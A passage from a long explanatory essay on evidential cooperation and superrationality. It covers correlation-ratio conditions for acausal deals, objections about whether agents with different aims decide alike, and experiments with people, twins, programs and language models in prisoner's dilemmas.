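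Now suppose there are equal and very large numbers of clippers and staplers. A clipper's own paperclip no longer matters much, but its choice to give one up is evidence that each of the other clippers is more likely, by 0.2, to do the same. If each stapler makes k paperclips in return for six staples, clippers gain when 0.1k is more than 0.2, so k must be more than 2. Staplers gain when 0.1 × 6 is more than 0.2k, so k must be less than 3. Both groups therefore gain when k is between 2 and 3.

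If there are twice as many clippers as staplers, the range becomes 4 to 6. Each stapler has to do more, but it also receives more. A deal therefore exists or not regardless of how many agents are on each side, and Finnveden's condition doesn't mention their numbers. A deal is possible when

(clippers' ratio × staplers' ratio) × (clippers' leverage × staplers' leverage) > 1,

where leverage is how much a group can do for the other's aim per unit of its own that it gives up. Here both ratios are 0.5 and the leverages are 6 and 1, so the product is 1.5. If Δ within each group were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the product would be 0.67. Clippers would then want more than three paperclips and staplers would make fewer than two, and changing the size of either group would not close the gap.

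This condition is harder to meet than it looks from one player's ratio, because agents on the other side need a good enough ratio too. Finnveden expects the product of the two ratios to be below 1 in all reasonable situations, though he hasn't proved it. An agent might have a ratio above 1 if it thought EDT was more popular among agents with other aims than among those who shared its own. But the same difference in popularity would give those other agents a correspondingly low ratio.

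Finnveden also assumes that both groups know how many agents are on each side. If they disagree, a deal that would benefit both may look bad to one of them. He points out that they could naturally disagree, because each agent may take its own existence as evidence that agents of its kind are common.

### What each side believes about the other

Treutlein puts beliefs of this kind at the centre of his model. All agents start with the same opinion of how common each type is, and each then revises that opinion after learning its own type. Consider a compromise between two types in a very large population. By the standards of one of them, the compromise is an improvement when

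p(other) × gain > p(own) × loss.

Here p(other) and p(own) are the probabilities this type assigns to another agent being of the other type or of its own type. The gain is how much more an agent of the other type does for this type's aims under the compromise, and the loss is how much less an agent of its own type does for them. With more than two types, the total gain is the sum of the gains from each of the other types, each multiplied by that type's probability. Every type has to pass this test for everyone to benefit.

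The condition has no Δ because Treutlein compares a world where all the agents concerned adopt the compromise with one where none do. But since his model gives less weight to types with fewer cooperators, a type with half the Δ counts as if it were half as common. In the Nguyen and Aldred model, the agents with different aims make up 99% of the population, and the lower Δ reduces their weight to 98%. The weighted gain is then 0.98 × 3 cents, or about 2.9 cents, and the weighted loss is 0.02 × 97 cents, or about 1.9 cents. The gain exceeds the loss by the same proportion as before, apart from the player's own dollar.

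An agent who is certain that everybody else shares her aims has nobody to trade with. But being rare, or dealing with a rare type, hinders trade much less than disagreeing about who is rare. In one of Treutlein's examples, everyone agrees that three-quarters of agents are of one type and the rest are of the other. Each agent has the same resources, which yield diminishing returns. If the agents adopt the Nash bargaining solution, weighting each type by its numbers, expected utility rises from 0.75 to about 0.92 for the common type (a 23% gain) and from 0.25 to about 0.39 for the rare type (56%). In another example, the two types are equally common, but each agent thinks three-quarters of the others are like itself. Both types then gain only 5%.

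Treutlein also asks whether agents would have reason to stick to a compromise. He uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's act has the best expected result given what that act indicates about the others. Any compromise that leaves every type at least as well off as it would be if all agents served only themselves can be a dependency equilibrium. A great many compromises meet this condition, so the agents still have to settle on the same one without talking. Treutlein thinks the Nash bargaining solution could be an obvious enough choice. If the agents' choices are independent, the only equilibria left are those in which each agent serves its own aims.

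Treutlein's results depend on several assumptions. Utilities must add up across agents, as they do for someone who cares about total welfare but not for someone who cares about the average. All types must also hold the same beliefs before they learn who they are. He says that dropping this assumption might reduce the gains further or make the analysis break down completely.

### How fast the gains shrink

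Nguyen and Aldred assume that a cooperator produces three times as much value as a defector. They suggest that helping could produce more value than the helper gives up because agents are good at different things, because some aims are easy to pursue together, or because the first resources spent on an aim do more good than later ones. To illustrate the second reason, they quote Richard Ngo's example of a society that values only happiness. It could give its people meaningful relationships without making them much less happy, and so please a distant society that values only relationships.

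Treutlein calculates how much agents could gain from cooperating because of diminishing returns alone. Two types of agent are equally common, each agent has one unit of resources, and the benefit to an aim is the square root of what an agent spends on it. Suppose first that each type thinks half the other agents are of the other type. If every agent spends everything on its own aims, each type gets a benefit of 1 from half the agents, an average of 0.5. If every agent splits its resources evenly between the two types' aims, each type gets √0.5, or about 0.71, from every agent, which makes both types 41% better off.

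Now let q be the probability that each type gives to another agent's being of the other type, and p the probability that it is of the same type. The best symmetrical compromise gives each type a proportional gain of

√[1 + (q/p)²] − 1.

When q is small, the gain is about half the square of q/p, so halving q reduces the gain to about a quarter. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", a term he takes from Armstrong. An agent with a smaller q expects less in return for the same help, so it offers less. The other type does the same, so the two reductions multiply.

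The gains shrink more slowly if the benefit is the logarithm of what an agent spends. Treutlein works out this case for agents with 100 units of resources and for agents with a billion. His formulas give these gains:

| Belief in the other type (q) | Equivalent correlation ratio (q/p) | Square root | Logarithm, 100 units | Logarithm, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
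| 25% | 1/3 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 1/9 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 1/19 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.3% |

The second column follows from treating a lower Δ as a lower belief. Two equally common types with a correlation ratio of 1/3 are in the same position as two types who each think that only a quarter of the others differ from them. (If correlations are weak, the gains are percentages of the part of the outcome that depends on the agent's choice.)

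With square-root returns, agents whose q is 10% give only 1.2% of their resources to the other type's aims. With logarithmic returns, they give 10%, because a small part of a large budget achieves nearly as much as the whole. An agent with a billion units who gives a tenth to the other type's aims does only 0.5% less for its own aims, and does 89% as much for the other type's as it could with the entire billion. Treutlein connects this case with Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", where reaching some agreement matters far more to everyone than getting a bigger share of the gains.

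A low correlation ratio therefore reduces the gains from cooperation less when agents can choose how much to give. Nguyen and Aldred's agents have only one way to help, and in a large population they should refuse if the ratio is below 0.33. Treutlein's agents can still gain at that ratio, by 5% with square-root returns, or by 30% with logarithmic returns and a billion units, because they can provide only the help that requires the smallest sacrifice. With logarithmic returns and only 100 units, however, no trade is possible once q falls below 1%, because the most an agent would give is too little to benefit the other type.

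## Whether agents with different aims decide alike

When help is worth three times what the giver gives up, an agent in a large population should cooperate if its correlation ratio is above about a third. Nguyen and Aldred's model has a ratio of 0.5, which is above this threshold, but the 0.1 that Finnveden treats as a minimum is below it. Nobody has measured the ratio, and the disagreement about it is over how much an agent's aims affect its decision whether to cooperate.

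The copy model can make the disagreement more exact. Suppose there is a probability g that another agent, whatever its aims, settles the question by the same general reasoning as the player and so does what she does. If the agent shares her aims, there is a further probability a that it does what she does because of considerations specific to those aims. Δ is then g for agents with different aims and g + a for agents with the same aims, so

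correlation ratio = g / (g + a).

These are Nguyen and Aldred's figures if g and a are both 0.001. The ratio falls below a third when a is more than twice g, and is 0.1 when a is nine times g.

### Identical reasoners with opposed aims

The case for a high ratio is based on the idea that an agent's reasoning and its goals vary independently. *One David Lewis defects on another* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an extreme example. Two robots from the same manufacturer reason identically about prisoner's dilemmas but are loyal to opposing gangs. Each would serve an extra month in prison to have the other imprisoned for a year. Neither robot can choose differently from the other, so Δ is 1 even though they are enemies. Δ can't exceed 1 between members of the same gang, so the correlation ratio is at least 1.

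The robots show that two agents can reason alike but have different aims, not how often this happens. Buhler thinks Oesterheld's case for cooperating with distant agents requires that what makes two agents decide alike usually has little to do with what gives them their aims. If that is true, the agents whose decisions correlate with a player's are a fair sample of all superrational cooperators, and a is close to zero.

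*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, by Nguyen and Aldred, reports a conversation in which Oesterheld estimated the value of superrational cooperation. He estimated that a universe where agents who face decisions like his act on superrational cooperation would be as good, by his standards, as one where they don't but those who share his values have between 1.5 and 5 times the resources. In Nguyen and Aldred's model of a million agents, cooperating is 1.5 times as good as defecting if the ratio is about 0.52. Even a ratio of 1 makes it only 2.9 times as good, so Oesterheld's upper figure also requires gifts that bring recipients more than three times what givers lose.

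Independence alone doesn't guarantee a high ratio, because an agent's aims also affect its calculations. Suppose one follower of EDT wants less suffering and another wants more great art, and each asks whether a compromise would serve her own aim. The first cooperates because she calculates that distant agents could prevent a lot of suffering while giving up very little. Her choice is good evidence about others who want less suffering, since they will make the same calculation. It is weaker evidence about the art lover, who has to calculate what distant agents would give up to make art. As agents calculate more carefully, a may grow relative to g, even if they all calculate in the same way.

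Agents might also reason alike because success requires it. If good habits of inference are much the same everywhere, as Oesterheld suspects, g will be higher. But although an agent soon suffers for misjudging falling rocks, it never finds out if it has misjudged its correlation with distant strangers, so successful agents could agree about physics and still disagree about decision theory. They could also converge on CDT. One commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suspects that evolution would favour CDT in the long run, though humans clearly don't all follow it. Committed causalists would defect whatever the player did, so convergence on CDT would give her no reason to cooperate.

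### One abstract choice

Defenders of a high ratio therefore need a question that agents can answer without bringing in their own aims. Nguyen and Aldred propose one in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*. Each agent asks whether to commit, from now on, to benefiting the combined aims of everyone who cooperates in this way. Nguyen and Aldred are optimistic that this commitment is natural enough to occur to many different agents, that agents are able to make it, and that they are all in a reasonably similar position when they consider it. If so, each agent's decision to commit is evidence that the others will commit too, even if one agent could later build hospitals and another could only plant forests.

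Without such a common question, two agents may not agree about what it means to defect. Nguyen and Aldred describe an agent with three options. It can pay $1 so that the player gets $10, keep its $1 and give her $1 at no cost to itself, or just keep its $1. She may regard the second option as doing nothing, while the agent regards the third as doing nothing. The two would then measure cooperation from different starting points, and could easily disagree about what she should do in return. Nguyen and Aldred think such differences only reduce the value of evidential cooperation, though they mention an unpublished argument that the differences make it irrelevant in practice.

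### Matching unlike actions

Finnveden has a more detailed proposal for agents with different options. He counts "decide by following this procedure" as an action in its own right. An agent who follows his procedure considers everyone else who is deciding what to do, and looks for a joint policy, which assigns an action to each of them. The policy should meet three conditions:

1. She expects her own aims to do better if she follows the policy than if she simply pursues them, given how much likelier this makes the others to play their parts.
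2. Every other agent expects the same for its own aims, given its own beliefs about how the agents' choices are correlated.
3. Agents can settle on the policy without talking, perhaps because it divides the gains fairly and nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

This would answer the worry about the art lover. She and the person who wants less suffering would each look for a policy that takes account of both their aims, rather than reasoning separately from their own, and then do their part of it. Finnveden thinks one agent's choice to follow this procedure is plausibly analogous to another's, because the argument for following it does not refer to anyone's particular situation.

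In one of his examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount of his own money. Neither sees what the other does before choosing. Each thinks that the other is 50 percentage points more likely to follow the procedure if he or she does, so Δ is 0.5 both ways. If the policy tells Bob to send x dollars, then

- Alice expects to gain 0.5x − 1;
- Bob expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − x.

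Alice benefits if x is more than $2, and Bob benefits if it is less than $2.50. At $2.33 they each expect to gain about 17 cents, and Finnveden thinks this equal division may be the most natural choice.

The general condition comes from combining the two agents' requirements. Let Alice lose l<sub>A</sub> to give Bob g<sub>B</sub>, and let Bob lose k × l<sub>B</sub> to give Alice k × g<sub>A</sub>, where Bob can choose any positive k. Write Δ<sub>A</sub> for what Alice's choice indicates about Bob's, and Δ<sub>B</sub> for the reverse. Alice benefits if Δ<sub>A</sub> × k × g<sub>A</sub> > l<sub>A</sub>, and Bob benefits if Δ<sub>B</sub> × g<sub>B</sub> > k × l<sub>B</sub>. Multiplying these together removes k, and some deal will suit both agents when

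Δ<sub>A</sub> × Δ<sub>B</sub> × (g<sub>A</sub> / l<sub>B</sub>) × (g<sub>B</sub> / l<sub>A</sub>) > 1.

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 5, or 1.25. If both Δs were 0.4, the product would be 0.8. Alice would then want more than $2.50 and Bob would send less than $2, so they could not make a deal.

When Alice and Bob each belong to a vast group with the same aims, the correlation ratios replace the two Δs, as they did for the paperclip and staple makers. If both groups have the same ratio, it must exceed 1/√5, or about 0.45. Agents can therefore use Finnveden's procedure to work out which actions match, but they still have to estimate how likely agents with other aims are to follow it.

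Finnveden acknowledges that, besides following this procedure or simply pursuing its own aims, an agent could look for a different procedure that favours it more. Real agents can also only approximate the ideal, by guessing at one another's beliefs. He is unsure whether one agent's rough attempt is evidence that others will carry out a much more sophisticated version.

Matching is also harder when the evidence runs in only one direction. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's, with no other connections. Nguyen and Aldred tentatively conclude that Alice should help Charlie, the agent whose choice is evidence about hers. Doing so is evidence that Bob will also help the agent whose choice is evidence about his, who is Alice. Helping Bob would instead be evidence that Bob will help Charlie, which doesn't benefit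 Alice.

### Whether the commitment lasts

A commitment made in the abstract is useful only if the agent later acts on it. One commenter, who objected that later sacrifices may be evidence only about agents facing similar ones, calls Nguyen and Aldred's three claims a "huge crux". The commenter finds the claims somewhat plausible but remains unconvinced, because sincerely intending to do something is different from making one's future self do it.

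Suppose a player resolves today to help a broad range of aims, and a year later she could do something excellent for those aims but much less good for her own. The commenter thinks that doing it would give her no further evidence that her earlier self was truly bound, because she would already know whether she chooses by maximising everyone's combined aims.

She could try to bind herself indirectly, for example by spending time among people with different values until she came to share some of their concerns. The commenter worries that she might irreversibly change her values because of a difficult argument she later rejects, and that the result could still fall far short of the full commitment. The commenter also thinks that a more specific plan makes her decision more unusual, so fewer distant agents face anything like it.

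DiGiovanni raises the same kind of difficulty with the case of a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they reach a cash machine. Before the journey, she wants to be someone who will pay, but once she is at the machine, she would be better off keeping her money. DiGiovanni thinks her incentives really have changed, and he sees no independent reason for her later choices to follow her earlier plans. An updateless agent would pay anyway. The abstract commitment therefore needs agents who are updateless or can physically bind themselves, and both may be rare.

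DiGiovanni also objects to regarding oneself as an algorithm that runs in many places, a view that would make the commitment seem more natural. On this view, two agents who run the same algorithm with different aims are in some sense making one decision together. DiGiovanni replies that a copy of him is not him, and that seeing oneself as an algorithm is a substantive claim that needs its own defence. An evidentialist can agree with him and still treat her choice as evidence about others, but she then has to ask how good that evidence is.

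### Shared origins

DiGiovanni's main objection to evidential cooperation is that an agent's decision may be much better evidence about agents who share its aims than about those who don't. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* sketches a model of decision-making on which this difference is plausible. He concludes that this is a key reason to doubt whether evidential cooperation should change what humans or early AI systems do, and that it probably applies to advanced superintelligences too. He later wrote that the argument "basically holds up". In terms of g and a, which are not his notation, his objection requires a to be several times larger than g. The calculations about suffering and art show one way this could happen.

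Buhler reached a similar conclusion in June 2023 and considers DiGiovanni's version better. His own argument depends on the premise that agents who decide alike usually have a common origin, which also shapes their values. To support it, he imagines Alice playing two prisoner's dilemmas after lunch, one against her pre-lunch self and one against a randomly chosen superrational agent from elsewhere in the universe. He hopes readers would bet very confidently that her earlier self is more likely to decide as she does. He compares this with biology, where two animals that look and behave alike usually have a recent common ancestor, though unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features.

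Buhler also thinks two agents need more than a shared decision theory to decide alike. They must have received compatible evidence and must process evidence about their correlation in similar ways. Human reasoning is unstable enough that Alice's conclusion might depend on her mood or on who explained the argument to her, so even two versions of Alice on different days might not be correlated.

His bet supports a weaker claim than his conclusion requires. It compares a near-copy with a stranger, while the correlation ratio compares everyone who shares Alice's aims with everyone who doesn't. If she wants less suffering, most of the agents who want the same may live in distant civilisations and have nothing to do with her genes or upbringing. Suppose Δ is 0.5 for near-copies of Alice and 0.01 for all other agents, whatever their aims. The ratio then depends on how many of the agents who share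 her aims are near-copies:

| Near-copies among agents who share her aims | Average Δ, same aims | Δ, different aims | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0105 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.0149 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.059 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.255 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

An agent with a common, simple aim could therefore have a high ratio even if Buhler is right about origins. An agent who cares about something very specific, such as preserving the songs of her own village, probably shares that aim with few agents other than near-copies of herself, so her ratio would be low.

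Buhler's point about fragility may even weaken his point about origins. If a change of mood can break the connection between Alice before and after lunch, Δ is lower for near-copies too. Halving every Δ leaves the ratio unchanged, and in a large enough population only the ratio matters. Fragility supports his conclusion only if it weakens the connections between agents with different aims more than those between agents with the same aims. This is plausible, but it needs a separate argument.

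Buhler also worries about which aims Alice should help. Even if some of the agents who correlate with her have different aims, those aims may not be typical of cooperators in general. They would be whatever aims are compatible with reasoning very much like hers, and Buhler thinks predicting them would require impossibly detailed simulations. Alice could make sacrifices for the wrong aims and get nothing in return. He recommends that she go on pursuing her own aims until someone finds strong evidence about who her counterparts are, though he warns that he states his views more strongly than he holds them. This worry doesn't lower the ratio, but it makes a high ratio harder to act on.

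### Humans and AI systems

Humans and AI systems have very different origins but may be able to follow the same arguments. Finnveden considers a person who favours EDT and believes that hardly anyone follows it before human-level AI arrives, while many AI systems do. This person might reasonably think that her choices are stronger evidence about what the average AI system will choose than about what the average human will. In this example, a shared decision theory matters more than a shared origin, which is the opposite of what Buhler expects.

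However, one agent's choice may be evidence about the other's but not vice versa. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred suggest that a distant superintelligence might already know everything about humans, including what they do. Its own choice would then give it no new evidence about theirs, as when the postal worker revealed the other players' answers. If Δ<sub>B</sub> is zero, the product in Finnveden's condition is also zero, so no deal is possible however much each side could do for the other. Nguyen and Aldred say that updatelessness might help.

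### Evidence that would change the estimate

Surveys could test whether decision procedures and aims are independent, at least among humans. For example, researchers could check whether philosophers who take one box in Newcomb's problem have the same range of moral views as those who take two. If they did, that would support Oesterheld's premise. But people can give the same answer for different reasons, so the survey would provide little evidence about how strongly their decisions are connected.

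It would be more informative to change the argument and see who changes their mind. Researchers could present a case for cooperating to people with various aims, then raise an objection unrelated to those aims. If people with different aims gave up cooperating about equally often and for the same reasons, that would suggest that general reasoning drives the decision and g is relatively large. If they mostly responded to points about their own aims, a would be larger.

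These tests are easier to run with computer programs because an experimenter can give opposite aims to two copies of one program, or the same aim to two unrelated programs. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* mentions a preprint on language models, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own? Similarity Signals Can Induce Cooperation*. To learn about the correlation ratio from similarity signals, an experimenter would have to vary similarity of reasoning separately from similarity of aims.

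Until there is better evidence, a player will have to act on several estimates at once. She shouldn't simply average the ratios, because the estimates with the largest Δs have the most effect on what she can expect to gain or lose. The following figures come from applying three estimates to Nguyen and Aldred's model of a million agents:

| Estimate | Δ, same aims | Δ, different aims | Ratio | Gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
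|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aims hardly matter** | 0.002 | 0.0018 | 0.9 | $33.09 |
| **Strong correlation among those who share aims** | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.1 | −$135.55 |
| **Weak correlation with everyone else** | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | −$14.43 |

If she thinks the first two estimates are equally likely, cooperating loses her about $51 on average, so she should defect. If she thinks the first and third are equally likely, cooperating gains her about $9 on average, so she should cooperate. The average ratio is 0.5 in both cases. So the possibility that agents who share her aims are strongly correlated with her counts more against cooperating, for someone who is undecided, than the possibility that agents with other aims are barely correlated with her.

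## Experiments with people, twins and programs

Experimenters can measure how often similar agents make the same choice and test whether people act as though their own choice were evidence about someone else's. But no experiment shows what the other players would have done if one player had chosen differently, so Oesterheld considers superrationality itself untestable. The results are evidence about how large Δ might be and how people reason, but they can't settle whether cooperating was rational.

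Counting matches also exaggerates the connection between two agents when one choice is popular. Suppose each agent in a pair cooperates with probability x. Unconnected agents then make different choices 2x(1 − x) of the time, and a positive Δ lowers that share in proportion. So

Δ = 1 − (share of pairs that differ) / [2x(1 − x)].

If 30% of players cooperate, unconnected pairs make the same choice 58% of the time. For Δ to be 1/3, pairs would have to match 72% of the time. An outsider with data on many pairs would estimate Δ this way. A player who knows her own motives or the other player's habits may have a lower Δ.

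### Hofstadter's twenty friends

Fourteen of the twenty people who answered Hofstadter's letter defected. Hofstadter (1985) records what they told him on the telephone in *Sanity and Survival*, the part of his book that reprints the column. David Policansky compared the game to a choice between two buttons, one of which always pays more. Robert Axelrod, known for his work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played once. Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, since he thought his choice wouldn't affect anybody else.

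The cooperators Hofstadter quotes didn't appeal to similarity either. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Dan Dennett said he would feel better spending a little money gained by cooperating than more money gained by defecting, and Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Hofstadter complains that these were the wrong reasons. The game therefore had few if any superrational players, and it shows very little about how such players' choices are connected.

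Of the 190 pairs among the twenty players, 106 (56%) made the same choice. That is slightly below the 58% for unconnected pairs, but only because each cooperator has one fewer cooperator to match among the other nineteen players. Δ can't be estimated from one group playing once. An experimenter would need many groups, or many separate pairs, to see whether cooperators tend to be grouped with other cooperators.

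Hofstadter found that his friends were predictable as a group. The first seven answers he describes were five Ds and two Cs, which suggests a final count of about 14 to 6, and the actual count was 14 to 6. He takes this as a sign that people under similar mental pressures divide in similar proportions. But in the Beta model, a player who starts from a uniform prior and hears seven answers has a Δ of only 1/10, which is too low to justify cooperating even with Oesterheld's milder payoffs.

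Similar players can also share their doubts. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician who argued for defecting, invented a game in which twenty people sit in separate cubicles with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but a single push leaves those who refrained with nothing. Refraining has the higher expected payoff if each of the other nineteen independently has less than about an 11% chance of pushing. Hofstadter would refrain without hesitation, and Wolf would push. Hofstadter worries that a player who wavers slightly will realise that the others are probably wavering too, which gives her a much better reason to waver. He calls this "reverberant doubt" and suspects that clever players would suffer from it most.

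### Learning the other player's choice first

A better test of whether people treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's is to tell them the other player's choice first and see whether they behave differently. Shafir and Tversky (1992) reported such an experiment in *Thinking through uncertainty*, though they designed it to study how people reason under uncertainty. As *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks* describes it, each participant played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different opponent. In some games, the experimenters told participants that they had been randomly picked for a bonus group and would learn the opponent's choice before making their own.

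Participants defected 97% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected and 84% when they knew the opponent had cooperated. When they didn't know the opponent's choice, they defected only 63% of the time. Psychologists call this the disjunction effect. It is puzzling because someone who would defect whatever the opponent chose seems to have no reason to cooperate when the choice is unknown. If every participant reasoned this way, the defection rate when the choice was unknown would lie between 84% and 97%.

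Oesterheld notes that an evidentialist could behave like this, because learning the opponent's choice removes the correlation, as the devious postal worker's predictions did. Kindness and concern for reputation explain the pattern less well. People with those motives should be most willing to cooperate when they know the opponent has cooperated, but only 16% of participants cooperated in that case, compared with 37% when they didn't know the opponent's choice.

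Other researchers have found the effect, but a weaker one. *Brainwave Phase Stability*, a paper on modelling irrational decisions, tabulates the results of seven other experiments with the same three conditions:

| Defection rate | Opponent known to defect | Opponent known to cooperate | Opponent's choice unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shafir and Tversky** | 97% | 84% | 63% |
| **Average of the seven** | 82% | 77% | 72% |
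| **Strongest of the seven** | 80% | 77% | 63% |
| **Weakest of the seven** | 77% | 83% | 80% |

In four of the seven, participants defected least when they didn't know the opponent's choice. In one, they defected as often when they didn't know the choice as when they knew the opponent had cooperated. In the other two, the defection rate when they didn't know fell between the rates for known cooperators and known defectors, as the standard argument predicts. On average, not knowing lowered defection by about 7 percentage points, compared with 28 in the original.

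Several other explanations don't involve evidence. Shafir and Tversky call the reasoning nonconsequential, and discuss "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though they could influence an outcome without really believing they can. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect with a Drift Diffusion Model* (2026) reviews two more. One is that people are reluctant to work through both branches of the decision, so they don't notice that defecting is better in each. The other is that people facing an unknown opponent pay less attention to differences in their own payoffs and more to differences in the opponent's.

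All of these explanations predict more cooperation with unknown opponents, so defection rates alone can't separate them. If people are treating their own choice as evidence of the opponent's, the extra cooperation should increase when they think the opponent resembles them. If they are failing to think through each possible case, it should shrink when the experimenter makes them write down what they would do in each one. I expect both to happen to some extent.

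### Choosing an act for what it indicates

Quattrone and Tversky (1984) looked for the same habit of mind outside the prisoner's dilemma. They led some participants to believe that people with healthy hearts could keep an arm in very cold water for longer after exercise, and others to believe the opposite. Participants then tended to shift their times in the direction they believed indicated a healthy heart, although doing so could not make their hearts healthier. Most denied having tried to change their times.

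Their other experiment concerned an imaginary election. Some participants read that turnout among the parties' own supporters would decide the result, and others read that voters with no party would decide it. A supporter's vote had the same tiny causal effect in both versions, but in the first it was also a sign of whether like-minded people would vote. Participants who read the first version were more willing to vote. Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion, a name an evidentialist would dispute. The result is better evidence than the disjunction effect that people respond to what their acts indicate, because the experimenters changed only which voters were said to decide the election. Still, participants only had to say whether they would vote, which takes no effort.

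Ilan Fischer (2009), in *Friend or Foe*, asked about similarity directly. Oesterheld reports that participants in Fischer's one-shot prisoner's dilemma were more likely to cooperate if they thought the opponent was likely to make the same choice as they did. An evidentialist who expects a match with the same probability whatever she does should cooperate if that probability exceeds

(T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

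With Hofstadter's payoffs for a single pairing, this is 5/7, or about 71%.

But the belief may follow from the choice. A person who has decided to cooperate out of kindness may tell herself that the opponent will cooperate too, to avoid feeling foolish, and a person who hopes to exploit a cooperator must expect the opponent to choose differently. These two people would produce Fischer's correlation even if neither reasoned from similarity. An experimenter could avoid this problem by setting the degree of similarity, but it is hard to give people a truthful figure for how similar they are to a stranger.

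### Twins

Identical twins are the closest people come to being copies of each other. Segal and Hershberger (1999) had identical and fraternal twins play the prisoner's dilemma with their own twin, and the identical pairs cooperated more. Superrationality predicts this, but so does Hamilton's rule, because identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary. Identical twins may also be fonder of each other. The game also ran over many rounds, so each twin had an ordinary causal reason to cooperate, because the other could reward or punish them in later rounds.

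A more informative experiment would separate the twins, have each play a stranger once, and check how often the two twins in a pair chose alike. To use invented figures, if 30% of the twins cooperated and identical pairs matched 70% of the time, the formula would give a Δ of 0.29. Fraternal pairs who matched 64% of the time would have a Δ of 0.14. Even then, because of the tickle defence, a twin who already knows how generous she feels could have a Δ well below the outsider's.

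### Programs that can see how alike they are

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, observe that most people never face a near-copy of themselves, whereas software is routinely copied. Two people may well use the same program to bargain on their behalf. The simplest way to make such programs cooperate is to have each one compare the other's code with its own, then cooperate if the two are identical and defect otherwise. But a program that follows this rule defects even against a copy of itself with one harmless change.

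*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that see only a single noisy number measuring how different they are. Two owners each submit a program to play a donation game in which c is 1. Each program cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than its threshold. In the main example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

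If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose one owner lowers her threshold to 0.9. Both programs then see a number between 0.1 and 1.1. Hers cooperates if the number is at most 0.9, which happens 80% of the time, and the other cooperates if it is at most 1, which happens 90% of the time. She saves 0.2 by giving less and loses 0.1b in gifts. If b is more than 2, she loses more than she saves, so she has no reason to change her program. This is the condition b > c/Δ again, with Δ = 1/2, because the other program's defection rate rises half as much as hers.

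This version of Δ is causal because the other program reads a number that depends on which program she submits. Her choice therefore makes the other program less cooperative, so an owner who follows CDT would also leave her threshold at 1. The paper takes the owners' point of view because this avoids the dispute about what the programs themselves should do.

Cooperation isn't guaranteed, even with a high b. If both thresholds are zero or lower, both programs always defect, and neither owner gains by changing her threshold. The same is true if both owners choose 0.5, in which case the programs cooperate half the time. More generally, the paper proves that with a suitable measure of difference, programs can sustain any outcome that gives each owner at least what she could secure against a hostile opponent. If the measure treats the players symmetrically and meets a few other conditions, the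 best stable outcome in a game like this one gives both owners the same payoff.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also tried to train neural networks to cooperate, in a version of the game where cooperating and defecting were both complicated functions. Mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. They trained two networks in turn, each to score as high as possible against the other's current version. In all 26 runs that started from random networks, the pair ended at or very near mutual defection, with an average score of −5.26. A network gains nothing by cooperating with similar opponents unless its opponent does too, and neither network was likely to start doing so by chance.

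In another 28 runs, each network first trained to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. After this initial training, the networks cooperated almost fully, but they unlearned some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. The pairs ended up partially cooperating in 26 runs, and the average score over all 28 was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Near-copies can therefore learn to cooperate, but in these experiments they needed the initial training to do so.

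### Language models told how similar they are

Experimenters can tell a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that its opponent is 60% similar and then run the same game again with 70%. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, did this with nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where b is 2 and c is 1. They told each model to maximise its own points, and that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own. They took ten answers at each level of similarity:

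| Model | As stated similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5** | Moves from always defecting to always cooperating |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Cooperates up to 70% of the time, at 80% similarity, then returns to defecting |
| **GPT 5.4 mini** | Always defects |
| **GPT-4o (from 2024)** | Mixes the two throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

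When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The six models in the first row reached full cooperation at similarity scores between 60% and 80%, possibly because they read "X% similar" in one of two ways. It can mean that the opponent does the same with probability X and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2X and defecting 1, so a model should cooperate above 50%. It can also mean that the opponent does the opposite when it doesn't do the same. Cooperating is still worth 2X, but defecting is worth X + 3(1 − X), so the threshold is 75%. The scores rose in steps of ten, so the first ones above the two thresholds are 60% and 80%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' written reasoning, the first more often.

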